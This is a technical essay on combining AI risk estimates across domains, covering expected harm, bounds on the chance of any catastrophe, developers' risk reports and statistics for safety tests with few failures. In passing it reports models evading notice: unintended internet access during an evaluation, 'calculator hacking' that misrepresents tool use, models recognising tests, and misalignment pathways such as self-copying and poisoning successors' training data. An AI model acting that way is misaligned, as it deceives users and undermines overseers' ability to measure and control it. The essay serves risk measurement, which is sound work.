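| Expected harm per use | a₁f₁h₁ + … + a_N f_N h_N | Yes |
| Probability of at least one serious harm | P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_N) | No |
| Worst domain | the largest of p₁, …, p_N | No |

The choice matters when a model changes. Suppose a developer replaces a model with a version that gives better everyday advice but refuses fewer dangerous biology questions. Most failures do no damage at all, so the average harm per failure is small outside biology:

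| | Everyday advice | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 97% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate, old and new | 0.2%, 0.1% | 1%, 1% | 2%, 4% |
| Average harm per failure | €0.01 | €1 | €1,000 |
| Chance of a serious harm in a year, old and new | 1%, 0.5% | 4%, 4% | 1%, 2% |

| Overall figure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over all use | 0.225% | 0.130% |
| Expected harm per million uses | €20,300 | €40,300 |
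| Chance of at least one serious harm, if the domains are independent | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Worst domain | 4% | 4% |

The failure rate falls by 42% while the expected harm doubles, so a developer who published only the failure rate would make the model look safer.

The forecasting results also apply to the failure rate and the expected harm, where the weights are the shares of use. Changes in these weights cause the same problem as in a price index. If biology's share of use rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, the old version's failure rate would barely change, but its expected harm would nearly double. Estimating the rates from a limited number of tests is a separate problem.

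Total expected harm is the sum of each domain's expected harm, even when the domains are dependent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. If a cyberattack made a biological attack more likely, the two would happen together more often and the worst years would be worse, but the total expected harm would not change as long as each domain's expected harm stayed the same. The developer has to count each loss only once, so if two attacks that would each destroy the same hospital network both happen, the loss is one network.

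The worst-domain figure depends on how the risks are divided into domains. If cyber is split into attacks on companies and attacks on infrastructure, at about 2% each, the old version's worst-domain figure falls from 4% to about 2%, although the model hasn't changed. Estimation errors also don't cancel out in this figure. If ten domains all have a true risk of 1% and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the largest estimate will average about 1.46%.

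If the figure is the probability of at least one harm, more information still can't hurt a forecaster who knows the true model, because the proof of this holds for any outcome. But adding up the domain probabilities no longer gives the right answer.

### Bounds on the chance of at least one harm

Let K be the number of domains that produce a serious harm in a year. Each domain adds 1 to K with probability pᵢ, so the average of K is p₁ + … + p_N, again whatever the dependence. K is at least 1 whenever any harm occurs, so the probability of any harm can't exceed that average. It can't be lower than the probability for any single domain either, because a harm there is enough. Therefore

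largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ the smaller of 1 and p₁ + … + p_N

Where the true value lies between these bounds depends on how much the harms cluster. If m is the average number of domains hit in those years when at least one is hit, then

P(at least one) = (p₁ + … + p_N) / m

For the old version in the example, the probabilities sum to 6%. If the harms never coincide, m is 1 and the chance of at least one harm is 6%. If the other two harms happen only in years with a cyber harm, m is 1.5 and the chance is 4%. This range is narrow enough to be useful because there are few domains, one dominates and all the probabilities are small. With many domains of similar size, the bounds can be too far apart to be of much use.

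### Eighteen risks at 10% each

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used a *Delphi study*, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. For 18 of the risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 was at least 10%, assuming that governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

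Taking exactly 10% for each of the 18, the expected number of risks that turn into catastrophes is 1.8. The chance of at least one depends on how they are related:

| How the 18 risks are related | At least one catastrophe | Five or more |
|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | 10% | 10% |
| A shared cause makes them cluster | 65% | 12% |
| Independent | 85% | 3% |
| They overlap as little as possible | 100% | 0% |

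If 18 risks each have a 10% probability and are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Adding the probabilities gives an upper bound of 180%, which sets no limit because no probability can exceed 100%. In the clustered case, one future in eight contains a common failure that raises every risk to 45%, and each risk is 5% in the other seven, so the average is still 10%. Compared with independence, clustering makes a future with no catastrophe more likely, but it also makes five or more catastrophes four times as likely. A single probability of "at least one" therefore doesn't show how likely multiple catastrophes are, which matters a good deal to anyone planning for the worst cases.

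Saeri and colleagues did not estimate any of these figures. They warn against reading their result as a high probability that at least one catastrophe will occur, because they did not assess the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. They describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so the 24 averages come from partly different groups of people.

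The published averages still set a lower limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, so anyone who accepts that number must put the overall chance at 21.5% or more. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures against AI risks, the highest average was 12%, which lowers that limit. Adding the averages still gives no upper limit below 100%, because all 24 were at least 5% and so sum to at least 120%.

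There is good reason to expect a figure well below the one that treats the risks as independent, because some of them overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon could belong both to "dangerous capabilities" and to "weapons and cyberattacks", which had an average of 21.0%. The sum would then count one such attack twice. Competition between AI developers, at 16.6%, is also listed, but it does harm largely by causing the release of unsafe systems, whose harms may appear under other headings.

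The definition of a catastrophe matters as much as the arithmetic. Forecasting tournaments that counted only events with more than 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Those probabilities don't contradict the Delphi averages, and the two sets should not be averaged together.

### Shared causes

The same training shapes a model's behaviour in every risk domain, and often the same safeguards and monitoring apply. An attacker who finds a phrasing that gets past the model's refusals may be able to use it to get help with malware as well as pathogens. Like Granger's common factor, such a weakness can be too small to notice in any one domain's tests and still dominate the total.

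Safeguards do fail without anyone noticing. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a safety report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic found it, and it affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risk. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that Anthropic learned of it only from a later review. If several domain estimates rely on staff noticing trouble, one weakness in detection makes all of them too low, and adding them up won't cancel the error.

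Some domains add risk by making catastrophes in other domains more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, counts sabotage by an AI model as a catastrophic risk because it could have this effect. Anthropic estimates that if sabotage made other catastrophes 50% more likely, its expected harm would be about half of theirs. If such sabotage had a 4% chance of happening, it would add 4% × 50% = 2% to the expected harm from the other catastrophes. A developer whose estimates for those catastrophes already allow for sabotage would count it twice by adding it again.

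Shared causes also matter when someone breaks the risk in a single domain into factors. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 report measures misalignment risk, the danger from a model acting against its developers' intentions, as expected catastrophic harm. The report splits most of this harm by type of misalignment, and for each type multiplies the probability that it occurs, the harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that Anthropic fails to prevent.

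The split is correct as algebra, but the factors are easy to get wrong. Anthropic's case depends heavily on the claim that its models are bad at covert action, meaning that they can't plan and carry out misaligned behaviour without leaving signs. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer thinks this claim has a 90% chance of being true:

| | Claim true (90%) | Claim false (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
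| Chance of hidden, severe misalignment | 0.1% | 10% | 1.09% |
| Fraction of the harm not prevented | 1% | 90% | 9.9% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.11%. The correct figure is 0.9 × 0.1% × 1% + 0.1 × 10% × 90% = 0.90%, about eight times as high. If hidden misalignment has occurred, the claim is probably false, so prevention will probably fail too. The second factor should therefore be the fraction of cases in which prevention fails given that misalignment has occurred, which is 83%.

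thezvi makes this objection in words: misalignment that is present throughout a model's behaviour must have escaped detection, so the developer has probably not prevented its harm. Anthropic allows for part of the problem. For this type of misalignment, it claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm, and it relies mainly on the argument that the misalignment is very unlikely in the first place.

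### Harms that belong to no listed domain

If a developer leaves out a domain, the sum of expected harms is too low by that domain's expected harm. The lower bound on the chance of any harm still holds, but the upper bound rises to p₁ + … + p_N + q, where q is the probability of a serious harm outside the listed domains, and nobody has tested for such harms.

Cyberattacks are an example of this. Anthropic's policy has no risk category or threshold for them, and the August report has no chapter on them, yet rud.is finds that cyber accounted for more of that report's changes than anything else. thezvi calls the omission odd, but understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. Some of the missing risk did enter the assessment through the misalignment rating. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as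 "low" instead of "very low" because of what models had done during cybersecurity evaluations.

For misalignment, Anthropic's August report describes eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or poisoning the training data of its successors. It also includes one term for harm through any other pathway and another for misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered. Anthropic judges both terms to be low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the support for this unsatisfying, since the argument about other pathways is essentially that Anthropic tried hard to think of them.

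thezvi suggests a stricter standard. Having an answer to eight listed dangers is good evidence about unlisted ones only if the developer did not design its defences with those eight in mind. A developer could approximate this by freezing its list of domains and later counting how many new incidents fit none of them. If three of the next twenty serious incidents fell outside the list, that would give a rough idea of how incomplete it was for incidents of that size, though not for catastrophes.

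Grunfeld and Griliches's argument for modelling the total is somewhat persuasive here, because a count of all serious incidents, whatever their domain, includes kinds of harm that no one thought to list. Such a count works for frequent, moderate harms. For catastrophes that have never happened, the count is zero, and the developer can learn very little from it.

### What developers and regulators require

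The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July sets separate thresholds for four threats: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that assesses each threat and includes an "overall risk assessment", for which the policy has no formula.

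Anthropic (2026) describes these reports on its website as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February report gives its conclusions in words:

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

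The overall judgement was that each of the four risks was low, with a caveat about AI progress speeding up. This is in effect the rating for the worst domain, since the highest rating in the table is also "low". Unless "low" has a number attached, the judgement puts no limit on the chance that at least one of the four occurs. If "low" meant 1% for each risk, that chance could be anywhere from 1% to 4%.

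The February report gives the formula for expected harm in a note on how Anthropic chooses which threats to prioritize. The formula multiplies the probability of each harm by its size and adds up the results for all harms. Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates this sum and at other times reasons informally.

A rating in words can also be wrong for a single domain. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded that the section did not adequately support the rating of "very low". An overall judgement built from such ratings is open to the same dispute.

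OpenAI also assesses risk by domain, and the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to release. This process leads to one decision about the model without producing an overall risk figure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act, may define catastrophic risk differently from the *Preparedness Framework*, so even two figures from the same developer might not be comparable.

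The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise sets critical capability levels separately for areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories set their own acceptance criteria for each risk, then decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The code lets them choose how to get from the separate risks to the overall one.

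Any overall figure also needs a stated scope. The Delphi experts judged AI as a whole, while Anthropic's Risk Reports cover one company's models. For each threat, Anthropic distinguishes between the risk its systems add on top of other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The added risk can be tiny while the industry-wide risk is large, so a low figure for one company isn't evidence that the industry's total is low.

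A regulator who wants to limit the chance of any serious harm can work backwards from the upper bound. Limiting the risk in each of four listed domains to 0.25% is enough to keep the chance of harm in any of them at or below 1%, however the risks depend on each other. Setting aside 0.2% for harms outside the list lowers the limit for each domain to 0.2%. With 24 domains and the same allowance, the limit is about 0.03%, which is far harder to demonstrate by testing.

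## Computing the overall figure from safety tests with few failures

A developer who takes "overall risk" to mean the failure rate over all use faces the same choice as the forecaster. The developer can work bottom-up by testing each domain separately, multiplying its failure rate by its share of use, and adding up the results. Or the developer can measure the rate directly by drawing a random sample of real use and counting the failures. A developer who has only test results can use a cruder direct method, ignoring the domains and dividing the total number of failures by the total number of tests. There are no lags to choose, but estimation error is still a serious problem because most safety tests find few failures or none.

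### Weighting the domains or pooling the tests

Suppose people use a model in 20 domains. Everyday advice makes up half of all use, and the model fails 1% of the time there. The other 19 domains share the rest equally, so each has a weight of 1/38, and the model fails 3% of the time in each. The true overall rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 3% = 2%. The developer knows the weights but not the rates, and runs n independent test prompts in every domain.

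An estimate of a failure rate f from n prompts has variance f(1 − f)/n. That is 0.0099/n for everyday advice and 0.0291/n for each of the others. The weighted estimate is right on average, and its variance is

(0.5² × 0.0099 + 19 × (1/38)² × 0.0291) / n = 0.00286/n

Everyday advice accounts for 87% of this, although it gets only a twentieth of the prompts.

The unweighted pool counts every prompt equally. On average it gives (1% + 19 × 3%)/20 = 2.9%, so it has a bias of 0.9 points. Its variance is smaller:

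(0.0099 + 19 × 0.0291) / (20² × n) = 0.00141/n

The two estimates have equal mean squared errors when 0.00286/n = 0.00141/n + 0.009², which gives n ≈ 18. Time series models have a similar break-even point. The table shows RMSEs in percentage points for these two estimates and two other methods. The last column uses the same total number of tests, 20n, on a random sample of real use.

| Prompts per domain | Weighted | Unweighted pool | Average of the two | Random sample of real use |
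|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.69 | 1.49 | 1.33 | 0.99 |
| 18 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

With fewer than 18 prompts per domain, the pooled estimate is more accurate, but its error never falls below 0.9 points, however many tests the developer runs. Averaging the two estimates works well for small samples, as it did for direct and bottom-up forecasts.

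The random sample is the most accurate at every size because it automatically puts half of its tests in the domain with half of the use. A bottom-up developer who also allocates tests in proportion to use gets a weighted estimate with a variance of 0.00098/n, almost exactly that of the random sample. In this example, the allocation of tests matters much more than the choice between the two routes.

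The pool's bias depends on how failure rates are related to use. The pool overstates the risk here because the most heavily used domain, everyday advice, is the safest. If everyday advice failed 3% of the time and the others 1%, the true rate would still be 2%, but the pool would give 1.1%. If failure rates were unrelated to shares of use, the pool would have no systematic bias.

Pooling is even worse when some of the tests are hard on purpose, as safety tests usually are. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand users over long conversations, avoids this problem. Its random sample of user messages contained only 40 that required memory of earlier conversations, too few for precise comparisons, so the benchmark includes 364 more of this kind. Every published rate for the traffic as a whole comes from the random sample alone, and the extra messages are used only for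 comparisons among messages that need memory.

### Sampling real use

OpenAI has tried forecasting the total directly on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random points in people's conversations with an existing model and had the new model write the reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad replies was the forecast of the new model's rate after release. The sample follows real use, so it needs no weights. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and for GPT-5.4 the team fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

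The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that followed. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test set of prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than simply forecasting that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

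The published figures also make it possible to check whether the errors cancel in a total. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the table adds up the rates per 100,000 replies. (One reply can belong to several kinds, so the total counts violations, which may exceed the number of bad replies.)

| New model | Sum of the nine forecasts | Sum that occurred | Sum for the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
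| GPT-5.1 | 182 | 233 | 195 |
| GPT-5.2 | 141 | 225 | 233 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 274 | 225 |

The summed forecasts were too low for all three releases, by 22%, 37% and 24%, and the previous model's total was closer each time. For GPT-5.4, six of the nine forecasts were too low and two were too high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest single-category errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and they have since corrected the difference they suspected most. This kind of error affects many categories at once, so it does not cancel out in the sum. Three releases are too few to tell how large it usually is.

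Outside researchers don't have a company's conversation logs. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With it, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to tell common failures from rare ones.

### When no test fails

Many safety tests end without a single failure, which doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand with the classic discussion of this point, in 1983. If the true rate is f, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

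1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Doctors call the approximation the *rule of three*. The formula also works for other confidence levels. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs for simulated robots, about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%.

Now suppose a developer runs 300 independent trials in each of 20 domains and sees no failures at all. The upper bound for each domain is about 1%. Adding the 20 bounds gives 20%, which looks alarming for a model that passed 6,000 tests. But the same data put a far lower bound on the sum of the rates:

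P(no failures in any domain) = (1 − f₁)³⁰⁰ × … × (1 − f₂₀)³⁰⁰ ≤ e^(−300(f₁ + … + f₂₀))

If f₁ + … + f₂₀ were above ln(20)/300 = 1.0%, this probability would be below 5%.

So the 95% upper bound on the sum of all 20 rates is 1.0%, the same as for a single domain. Adding the separate bounds gives too high a figure because each one allows for luck that would occur only once in 20 times. Adding them amounts to assuming that all 20 domains were that lucky together, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁶. A developer who wants a cautious total should therefore calculate one bound from all the data instead of adding up the bounds for each domain.

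Since no rate can exceed the sum of all the rates, the joint bound also implies, with 95% confidence, that the rates in all 20 domains are at or below 1.0% at the same time. The standard way to make 20 separate bounds hold together is to compute each at 99.75% confidence, which would give a weaker bound of 2.0% per domain. The bound on the sum rises to about 1.6% if one of the 6,000 trials fails, and to 2.1% if two fail.

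The bound on the failure rate over all use depends on how the developer spread the tests across domains. If one domain has half of the use, 300 clean trials in every domain limit the overall rate to 0.5 × 1.0% = 0.5%. If the developer instead divides the 6,000 trials in proportion to use, with 3,000 in that domain and about 158 in each of the others, the limit is 3/6,000 = 0.05%.

Adding up cautious estimates causes the same problem as adding up cautious bounds. Williams and colleagues avoid rates of exactly zero by estimating (K + ½)/(N + 1) when K of N replies fail, which is sensible for a single category. After 300 trials without a failure, this gives 0.17%. Over 20 such domains the estimates add up to 3.3%, more than three times the 95% upper bound on the sum, because the developer has added the extra half-failure 20 times.

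All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 prompts in a domain are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the domain has only 30 independent trials and its bound is nearly 10%.

A clean run, meaning a test with no failures, is weaker evidence of safety when the failure being tested for is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, that a model fails at a given rate and that it fails half as often. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on all 520 is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, and a model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass the whole test 59% of the time. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean run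 can't shift the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Kaur's solution is to test better instead of testing more. Suppose a skilled team of testers can make an unsafe model fail in 90% of its attempts and a safe one in 10%. One unsuccessful attempt then shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor of nine. If the unsafe model failed on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.05%, the same shift would take roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure. The 90% figure means little on its own, because a team that breaks safe models just as often learns nothing from its results.

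### Partial pooling of failure rates

Partial pooling works the same way for failure rates as for regression coefficients. A domain's own result gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + v), and the average across domains gets the rest.

Suppose each domain is tested with 50 prompts, and the true failure rates average 2% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between domains. Then τ², the variance of the true rates, is 0.0001, and v, the sampling variance, is about 0.02 × 0.98/50 = 0.00039. The weight on the domain's own result is 0.0001/0.00049, or about a fifth. A domain with no failures gets an estimate of 1.6%, and one with three failures (a raw rate of 6%) gets 2.8%.

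| Prompts per domain | Weight on the domain's own result | Estimate for a domain with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 1.6% |
| 195 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 61% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 0.3% |

Such estimates usually come from a *beta-binomial* model, which treats the domains' true rates as draws from a beta distribution. The distribution's concentration ν works like a number of imaginary extra tests at the average rate, so a domain's own N tests get a weight of N/(N + ν). In this example ν is 195.

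*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a full bottom-up method called HIP-LLM. The method divides use into domains such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. It partially pools the subdomains within a domain, then adds up the results with weights that reflect how people use the model. It takes a range of starting assumptions about ν and the average, and reports the resulting range of answers.

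The weights mattered a lot for some models. GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. Raising the second test's weight from 10% to 90% increases GPT-4o's failure rate for reasoning from about 13% to 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change raises its failure rate only from 11% to 15%.

Wrong weights can also cancel the benefit of a better statistical model. In one of their simulations, the true success rate was 58.6%, and each of the four subdomains had between 100 and 1,000 tests. When the subdomains were weighted by test-set size instead of real use, combining separate subdomain estimates missed the total by 1.27 points. HiBayES, another method with partial pooling, missed it by 1.28.

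HIP-LLM does not pool results across domains. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that coding and law draw on different skills, so failures in one are little evidence about the other. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) argues instead that a model's scores in different domains are strongly correlated, and that scoring each domain separately wastes that information. The second view seems more plausible for safety tests, because one set of refusals and filters often protects several domains. But safeguards built for a single domain, such as a classifier for biology questions, are a reason to keep that domain separate.

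Partial pooling helps most when the domains have very different numbers of tests. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with three tasks, one of which has few questions. That small task added so much noise that the usual resampling method found no difference between two models that really differed. A beta-binomial model reduces the noise. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stops testing a question once the answer is clear enough. Partial pooling gives steadier estimates there than full pooling or no pooling, because early stopping leaves every group with a different number of results.

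Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used partial pooling in a safety study with very few successes. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with AI models as well. The novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together model a procedure for making a virus. Four of the 77 novices with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The ratio of the completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. After seeing these results, the team fitted a model that partially pooled the tasks, and its estimate for the core tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

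Pooling made the interval much narrower but moved the estimate from below 1 to above 1, probably because participants with AI did better in four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. The new estimate is better only if AI's help with one task is good evidence that it helps with the others.

Partial pooling can also distort the total. In the example with 20 domains, one domain has a rate of 1% and the other nineteen have 3%, so the standard deviation between domains is only 0.44 points. With 50 prompts each, partial pooling gives a domain's own result a weight of 3%. Its estimate for everyday advice then averages 2.8%, although the true rate is 1%, and the overall figure is nearly as wrong as the unweighted pool's. The method minimizes the average error over domains, counting each domain equally, but the total depends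 mostly on everyday advice. A developer should keep a domain with half of all use out of the pool and test it thoroughly.

Predicting a long run without failures also requires more than an estimated failure rate. If a model is known to fail on 1% of tasks, its chance of completing 100 in a row without a failure is 37%. If its rate is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the average is still 1%, but the chance is 57%. HIP-LLM therefore predicts failure-free runs from the whole distribution of possible rates.

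### Failures too rare for the tests to contain

A random sample is nearly useless for measuring very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The bottom-up route works better for such failures if the developer knows roughly where they occur.

Suppose 1% of conversations are risky, and a model fails in 10% of those and in one in 100,000 of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.101%. A random sample of 1,000 conversations contains about one failure, so the standard error is as large as the rate. If the developer instead tests 500 risky conversations and 500 ordinary ones, and weights the two failure rates by each group's share of use, the standard error falls to about a fifth of the overall rate. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares several sampling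 schemes of this kind for models that work on computer code. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also divides cases into groups, but uses *importance sampling* within each group, which picks likely failures more often and gives each a smaller weight to correct for this.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a single request. A model's answers vary between attempts, so one harmless answer is weak evidence that it will always answer safely. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. They sampled answers from a less safe version of each model and weighted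 each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the less safe version. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking wording changes could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. This makes the average over many requests hard to estimate. If 99 wordings each fail once in a million times and one fails 10% of the time, the average rate is 0.1%, and a test that misses that one wording gives a figure 1,000 times too low.

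Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare probabilities without access to the model's internals by multiplying larger ones. If a tenth of replies exceed some level of severity, a tenth of those exceed a higher level, and a tenth of those exceed the highest, the probability of exceeding the highest level is 1 in 1,000. At each stage the method searches near the worst cases found so far, so it needed as few as 200 evaluations. The team tested ten open models and two commercial ones for needlessly long replies, and also tested the open ones for endless repetition. The prompts were artificial, and the probabilities varied considerably with the method used to generate the prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models, not as rates in real use, so a developer can't weight them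 by use and add them up.

The other approach is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p of a bad answer to each test request. They found that −log(−log p) for the worst request, the one with the highest p, rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted the line to the ten worst requests in a test and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

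Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a p of 0.1%, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1%. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. The straight line implies that it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests. It would be 3.07 at 10,000 requests, where p is 4.6%, and 2.05 at 100,000, where p is 13%. The developer should therefore expect a request that fails more than 1% of the time, even though it has never seen one.

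Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for help with dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to make each forecast and up to 90,000 to check it. Their forecast of the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 requests, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. With 1,000 test requests, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. For most of these tests they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers.

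Errors of this size change how a developer should add up the results. If one domain's failure rate is uncertain by a factor of 20 and another's by 20%, extra tests in the second domain barely improve the estimate of the total unless its rate is much larger than the first's.

### Where the comparison with forecasting breaks down

A central bank can fit a direct model to its long record of total inflation and check it, but nobody has such a record of AI catastrophes. If a certain kind of catastrophe has not occurred in four years, and the years are independent and alike, the 95% upper bound on its yearly probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. Adding up forecasts for each domain doesn't solve this problem, because domain tests measure how often a model gives a bad answer, and only a tiny and unknown share of bad answers leads to a catastrophe. The developer also can't compare the two methods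 on held-out past data. Such tests work for frequent failures, as in OpenAI's comparison of forecast and actual rates, but success there is weak evidence about events a million times rarer.

Test results also differ from real use by amounts that vary from one domain to the next. Williams and colleagues published GPT-5.4's failure rates on OpenAI's set of difficult prompts alongside the rates after release:

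| Kind of content | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures in real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | 146 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,234 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | none |

No single conversion factor would turn the first column into the second. Violence looks like a much bigger problem than sexual content on the difficult prompts, but sexual content is eight times as common in real use. Even a well-weighted sum of test rates would mostly reflect how hard the testers made each set of prompts.

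Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results may no longer show how it behaves in real use. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of them. Only 60 of the 6,000 clean trials in the earlier example, three in each domain, would be informative, and the upper bound on the sum of the 20 rates would rise from 1% to nearly 100%. Random samples of real conversations mostly avoid this problem, but they reflect past users, and attackers change their methods once a new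 model is out.

A measurement bias shared by all domains is harder to notice than one in a price index, because there is no official total to compare with. If the automated graders catch only 60% of failures in every domain, every rate is 40% too low, and so is every weighted sum of the rates, however many prompts the developer runs. False alarms also matter when failures are rare. If the true rate is 0.01% and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies, the measured rate is 0.11%, and false alarms make up more than nine tenths of it. The developer can correct for both errors by having people check random samples of the replies the grader passed and the replies it flagged. But human checkers can miss the same failures as the grader, particularly when a model hides what it is doing.

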